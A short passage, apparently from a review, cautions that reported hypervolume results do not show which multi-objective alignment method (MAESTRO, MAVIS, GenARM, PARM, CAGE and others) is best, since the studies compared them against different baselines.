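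These results don't show which method is best as of 2026. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives they tested, but they compared it with separately trained models, two versions of rewarded soups and two other single-model methods. They did not test it against MAVIS, GenARM, PARM or multi-objective decoding, and the tests of CAGE included neither MAESTRO nor MAVIS.
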